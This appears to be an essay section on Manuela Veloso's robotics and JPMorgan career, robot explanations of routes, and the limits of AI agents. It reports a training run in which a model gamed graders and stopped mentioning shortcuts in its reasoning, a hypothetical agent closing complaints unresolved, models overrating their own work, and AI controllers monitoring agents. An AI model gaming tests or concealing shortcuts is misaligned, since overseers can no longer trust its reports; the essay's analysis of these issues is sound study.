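| Abstraction (the vocabulary) | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns; landmarks such as offices and kitchens |
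| Locality (the part of the route) | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity (the amount of detail) | One overall statement; a summary for each floor; every stretch of the route |

In an invented example, a robot travels from office 5110 to office 6204, one floor up. It might tell a researcher who wants the whole route in detail, with landmarks, "I started at office 5110, followed the corridor to the elevator, rode up to the sixth floor, passed the printers and reached office 6204." It might tell someone who only wants to know how far it went on the upper floor, "I travelled 40 metres in 55 seconds on the sixth floor."

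The program produces these accounts by selecting the relevant part of the route, dividing it into segments and filling in sentence templates. Rosenthal and colleagues tested it on 24 routes with all 36 combinations of settings. The detailed accounts averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the overall statements averaged 10 to 18.

The test showed that the program could vary its accounts, but it did not require anyone to listen to them, so it offers no evidence for Veloso's claim that explanations lead to trust. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues that gives the claim some support. In that study, operators' trust and performance improved more when they could request information when they needed it than when they received explanations in a fixed sequence. This supports Veloso's emphasis on letting people ask questions, although trust is only useful if the answers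 are accurate.

Verbalization also leaves "Why are you late?" largely unanswered. The robot can report that a stretch took a long time, but the published templates only describe where it went, so it cannot explain that nobody came to press the elevator button.

The program also can't reliably report what a robot did while nobody was watching, because it works from the planned route and treats a finished trip the same as one the robot is about to take. If the robot took a detour, the account would be wrong. Avoiding this error requires a log of what happened, but an account based on the log will still repeat any mistake the robot made about its position.

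Language models can produce fuller accounts from such records. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) introduces RONAR, a system that uses a language model to narrate a robot's recorded experience and help people analyse failures. In the paper's evaluation, the narratives made recovery from failures more efficient. A language model can misdescribe a recording, but people can check its account against the original.

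### Reasoning that a model writes itself

A language model's account of its own decisions is much harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like the explanation Veloso wanted. Safety researchers have found it useful for studying how models behave, according to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). But the model generates this text the same way it generates the rest of its output, and the text can omit something that influenced the answer.

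Training can widen that gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming the test that graded its work. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

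In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

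A CoBot's account could not differ from its behaviour in this way, because a fixed program took every detail from the route and the map. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a log, kept by separate software, of the commands the agent ran and the files it changed. People can use such a log to answer Veloso's question about what a system did when nobody was in control. The log can show that an agent deleted a file, for example, but to learn why, people still depend largely on the model's own account.

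## Trust, risk and who does the work, 2014 to 2026

Alongside her technical work, Veloso argued publicly that people could live and work with robots and AI systems. She began with what robots could do for people and where they fell short, in a 2014 World Economic Forum talk that the Forum posted in 2015.

In May 2015, the journal Nature asked four researchers how to reduce the risks that intelligent machines pose to society, and published their answers as *Robotics* (2015). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned about autonomous weapons, which could choose and attack targets without a person making each decision, and urged AI researchers to take a position on them. Veloso wrote about the CoBots and argued that robots would complement people rather than replace them.

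Veloso's symbiotic autonomy helps when a robot might fail at a job that people want done. It does little about Russell's worry, which was that machines would do their job well for someone who intends harm, because a weapon that recognised its limits and asked its operator for help would be more effective.

Veloso already knew about such worries. AAAI lists her as a member of its panel on the long-term future of AI, which presented its work in 2009. The panel had separate groups on the control of AI, on disruptive advances, and on ethical and legal challenges.

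### The case for optimism

In The Verge's November 2016 interview, Brandom asked Veloso about the fear that AI would outpace human intelligence and doom humanity. "I am a complete optimist," she replied. People had invented the technology, she said, so it was up to them to use it well, and she trusted that they would because they knew it needed careful handling. She advised people to "leave the robots alone" and invest in education.

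She extended the argument a month later in an interview with the Portuguese news site Observador. According to CMU Portugal, she called AI a "wake-up call" and said that people would have to come together to make sure it could not dominate them. People had to reject that outcome themselves because technology does not "want" anything. In her February 2017 essay, Veloso again recommended education, this time so that people would create machines that benefit humanity.

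The argument is that people build AI, which has no wishes of its own, so whether it does good or harm depends on the people who build and use it. The way to get good results, then, is to educate them.

This is a reasonable account of deliberate misuse, including Russell's weapons, which exist only if people decide to build them. Education is a weak remedy even for misuse, because the engineers who design a weapon may be highly educated and know what it is for. Stopping them takes laws or treaties, which is closer to what Veloso told Observador about people coming together.

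The argument is weaker for accidents. People with good intentions can build a system that does something none of them intended. Designers usually can't specify everything they want, so they train or instruct the system to improve something they can measure. Suppose a bank wants to resolve customers' complaints faster and rewards an AI agent for each complaint it closes. The agent might learn to close complaints without resolving them. Nobody at the bank would want this, and the agent doesn't need any wishes of its own to do it.

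A Google training run accidentally discouraged a model from mentioning its shortcuts. Better training might have helped the engineers catch the mistake sooner, but they already had the right intentions.

Veloso's talks and essays from these years answer part of this reply. In her 2017 essay, she accepts that people need reason to believe that a system acts in their interest and follows their instructions. She proposed that people be able to question the system, which would let the bank's staff ask the agent why it had closed so many complaints. This would work if the staff noticed that something was wrong and the agent answered accurately. Veloso first took up the possibility of an inaccurate answer in 2026.

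### From corridors to a bank

Veloso took leave from Carnegie Mellon in July 2018 to start the AI research group at JPMorgan. In her 2019 lecture in New York, she suggested that her new job was much like her old one. According to NYU Tandon, the aim was to build an AI system that would work alongside the bank's employees, as the CoBots had with people at the university.

Veloso started alone at JPMorgan and built a team of more than a hundred within a few years, she recalled in *Why AI research really matters* (2026), an interview with Evident, a company that tracks how banks use AI. She spent the first few months listening to the bank's businesses, then organised the research into seven areas, including secure and private AI and safe human-AI interaction. The team also had seven goals. *AI Research at JPMorgan Chase with Manuela Veloso*, a TWIML AI podcast episode, covers the first three: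 eradicating financial crime, making data safe to share and perfecting the client experience. During her time there, by Evident's count, JPMorgan published nearly 40 percent of the research papers from the 50 banks Evident tracks.

Veloso described some of this work in the 2023 Engelmore lecture. One project at the bank was a system that made PowerPoint slides from employees' written requests. Like the CoBots, it had to match differently worded requests to the same skill. It collected data from different types of file and filled in a template with titles, text and figures. The employee could then correct the result in writing, for example by asking for black figure titles on every slide.

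Another project began when Veloso toured the trading floor. AIhub reports that she noticed the traders were deciding what to buy by looking at price graphs, without doing any calculations. She suggested that her team train a neural network to sort images of the graphs into "buy" and "don't buy". On historical data, the network matched people's decisions with 95 percent accuracy.

That figure measures how well the network imitated the traders, including their bad trades, not whether the network or the traders made money. How impressive it is depends on how often the traders bought. If they had decided against buying in 90 of every 100 cases, a program that always predicted "don't buy" would have been 90 percent accurate. If they bought about half the time, the figure means that the picture alone contained nearly all the information needed to predict a trader's decision.

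The team then trained a network on millions of such images to continue the line on a graph. It received a picture of the first 80 steps of a 100-step series and filled in the pixels for the last 20, without using a formula for how the values change. AIhub reports that the predictions were very close to the real values on average, but that may not be accurate enough for a trader. If a share costs $100, the network predicts $101 and the price falls to $99, the prediction is only about 2 percent off, but anyone who bought because of it has lost money.

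### The AI-first rule

Veloso ended the lecture with a rule for dividing work, which she called AI-first. For each task, an organisation asks whether AI could do all or part of it. If so, researchers develop the algorithms, and if not, a person continues to do the task. She expected AI to take on more tasks over time, and more complex ones.

Four years earlier, in New York, she had said that AI systems were "not going to be in the business of doing it all". Both statements can be true. Suppose a department has 100 tasks, and AI can do 30 of them this year and 90 in five years. People's share falls from 70 tasks to 10, but AI is still not doing everything. The 2019 remark therefore offers little reassurance about how much work will be left for people.

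A CoBot did what it could and asked a person for help with the rest, and its physical limits, such as having no arms, stayed the same from one errand to the next. Under the AI-first rule, people do whatever researchers have not yet automated, and the researchers' job is to shrink that share. As Veloso stated it, the rule divides work only by what AI can do and does not reserve tasks for people on other grounds, such as the need for someone to answer for a decision to refuse a loan.

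Veloso's reasons for expecting people to have a lasting role are fairly weak. In 2016 she compared the limits of robots with her own, such as speaking with an accent and not playing squash as well as someone else. The comparison makes it plausible that every system will be bad at something, but it doesn't show that people will be good at that thing or that the system will stay bad at it. In the 2017 essay, she wrote only that AI systems will "probably never" be able to do it all.

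A better reason comes from an example in the 2016 interview. A navigation app can find the fastest route, but it lacks information about whether the driver is in a hurry or would enjoy a detour past a museum. Veloso thought it should ask. A better algorithm does not remove this need for people, which makes it different from a CoBot's need for someone to press a button. The app has to get the driver's wishes from the driver in some way, even if it later learns to predict them. However, telling a system what one wants takes a few seconds and is rarely a job, so this dependence could last indefinitely while most paid tasks moved to AI.

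Later in 2023, Veloso put more weight on combining human knowledge with AI. At a symposium held by Evident, she said people have to accept that they need AI to evaluate all the information now available, but that they cannot give up on what they know either. Charter, a publication about the future of work, quotes her as calling this "the magic of putting the two things together".

In the abstract for a 2026 talk, published in NTU's *Speaker Profiles*, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University sets the goal that a person and an AI system together should outperform whichever of them is better alone. If an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrules it in eight, correcting six errors and spoiling two right answers raises the total to 94, while correcting two and spoiling six lowers it to 86. Adding a person helps only if the person can tell when the system is wrong. Kraus warns that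 this kind of awareness may become harder to maintain as systems become more autonomous and complex.

### Leaving JPMorgan

Veloso was still head of AI research when she appeared in the first episode of an AAAI podcast in November 2025. According to AIhub's *Generations in Dialogue*, she discussed teamwork, AI that assists people, and her excitement about connecting human knowledge with computers. On 23 January 2026, she joined three other former AAAI presidents on a panel called "The Future of AI" at the association's annual conference.

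She announced her departure from the bank four weeks later. Risk.net's *People* column links it to a reorganisation in which JPMorgan gave Guy Halamish, chief operating officer of its commercial and investment bank, responsibility for data and AI strategy there. Chief data and analytics officers would report jointly to Halamish and to the heads of their businesses. The bank declined to comment on her departure, so the link is uncertain, but it fits a wider shift described by Evident, in which banks are moving AI work from central teams into individual businesses.

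In the interview with Evident that April, Veloso was more worried about AI systems than she had been in 2016. She compared AI agents with the digital records that companies built up from the 1990s and now struggle to manage. She warned that without better control, the result might be "the wild west of AI agents". In a few years, she said, a company might not know what all its agents were doing, or whether they were "actually doing what they declare they do". It would also need ways to shut down agents that nobody used or that kept producing wrong results.

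Veloso's closest answer so far to the problem of good intentions was to propose AI agents that control other agents and that keep learning from people and from their own experience. The problem is that a company can deploy an agent for a sensible purpose and still get something else, and the agent's own description may not reveal it. She no longer presented education as the main remedy.

Such controllers could monitor far more activity than people can, but their value depends on whether they make different mistakes from the agents they monitor. Suppose agents mishandle 20 of every 1,000 tasks. A controller that catches 90 percent of the errors misses two. If the controller runs on the same language model as the agents and tends to make the same mistakes, it might catch only half and miss ten. To find out which kind of controller it had, the company would probably need people to check a sample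 of its decisions by hand.

The proposal also extends the AI-first rule to supervision. When AI does part of a task, checking the result is an obvious job for a person, as it was for the employee correcting the slides. Under the rule, AI should do the checking too if it can. In Veloso's version people still teach the controllers, but she did not say how much of the checking they should keep.

On 28 May 2026, Veloso gave a talk called "AI and Humans: The Journey" at the Lisbon Academy of Sciences. In the abstract, she names reasoning and the correctness of information as AI's main challenges (Veloso, 2026, *IA e Humanos*). Ten years earlier, her usual examples of limits were opening doors and understanding speech. This change supports her view that AI always has some limits, but it is also evidence against treating any particular limit as permanent.

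The abstract ends with "a seamless integration of humans and AI", in which agents collaborate and continuously learn. Veloso had used "seamless integration" in 2014 for abilities within one person, but by her 2022 lecture to doctoral students she was using it for the combined abilities of people and AI.

She remained enthusiastic about the technology, telling Risk.net in September, "It's not hype at all" (Xiao, 2026, *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*). She compared AI with electricity, whose present uses nobody could have imagined when it was new. The comparison is a good reason to expect surprises, but because electricity did not choose its own next step, it offers little guidance on how to supervise agents that choose theirs.

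### Whether AI still needs people

In the 2017 essay, Veloso predicted that AI systems would need humans "just as much as humans need AI". The two needs have no common scale, so it is hard to test whether they are equal. It is easier to check whether AI still needs people to get work done.

By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software suits agents because they can run a program, see whether it works and try again, but many office tasks have no such test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, therefore gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background information and use the necessary tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The leading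 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

A second round the following month included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings.

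They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for both of Veloso's proposals, because a system that overrates its own work is less likely to recognise when it needs help, and a controller with the same bias may approve another agent's poor work.

These results support Veloso's claim for one kind of work at one moment. Epoch is a single research organisation with demanding standards, and another employer might accept somewhat worse work if it is much cheaper. The scores may also be rising fast. If the two rounds used the same tasks and grading, the best Claude model gained 17 points in about a month. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task he set, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

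Robots are further behind. The abstract of *The Challenges of Human-Centered AI and Robotics*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICLR, states that AI in physical form is not ready for daily life. It says companies are investing heavily in humanoid robots that can see, move around and handle objects, but treating how robots interact with people as an afterthought. The companies assume that people will want a robot once it can do things, and the abstract cites more than 25 years of research on human-robot interaction as evidence against this.

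An abstract is not enough to establish this claim, which also comes from within the field said to be neglected. Still, Veloso's own deployments provide an example. The occupant who blocked a CoBot's way with cardboard boxes objected to its noise, not to anything it had failed to do.
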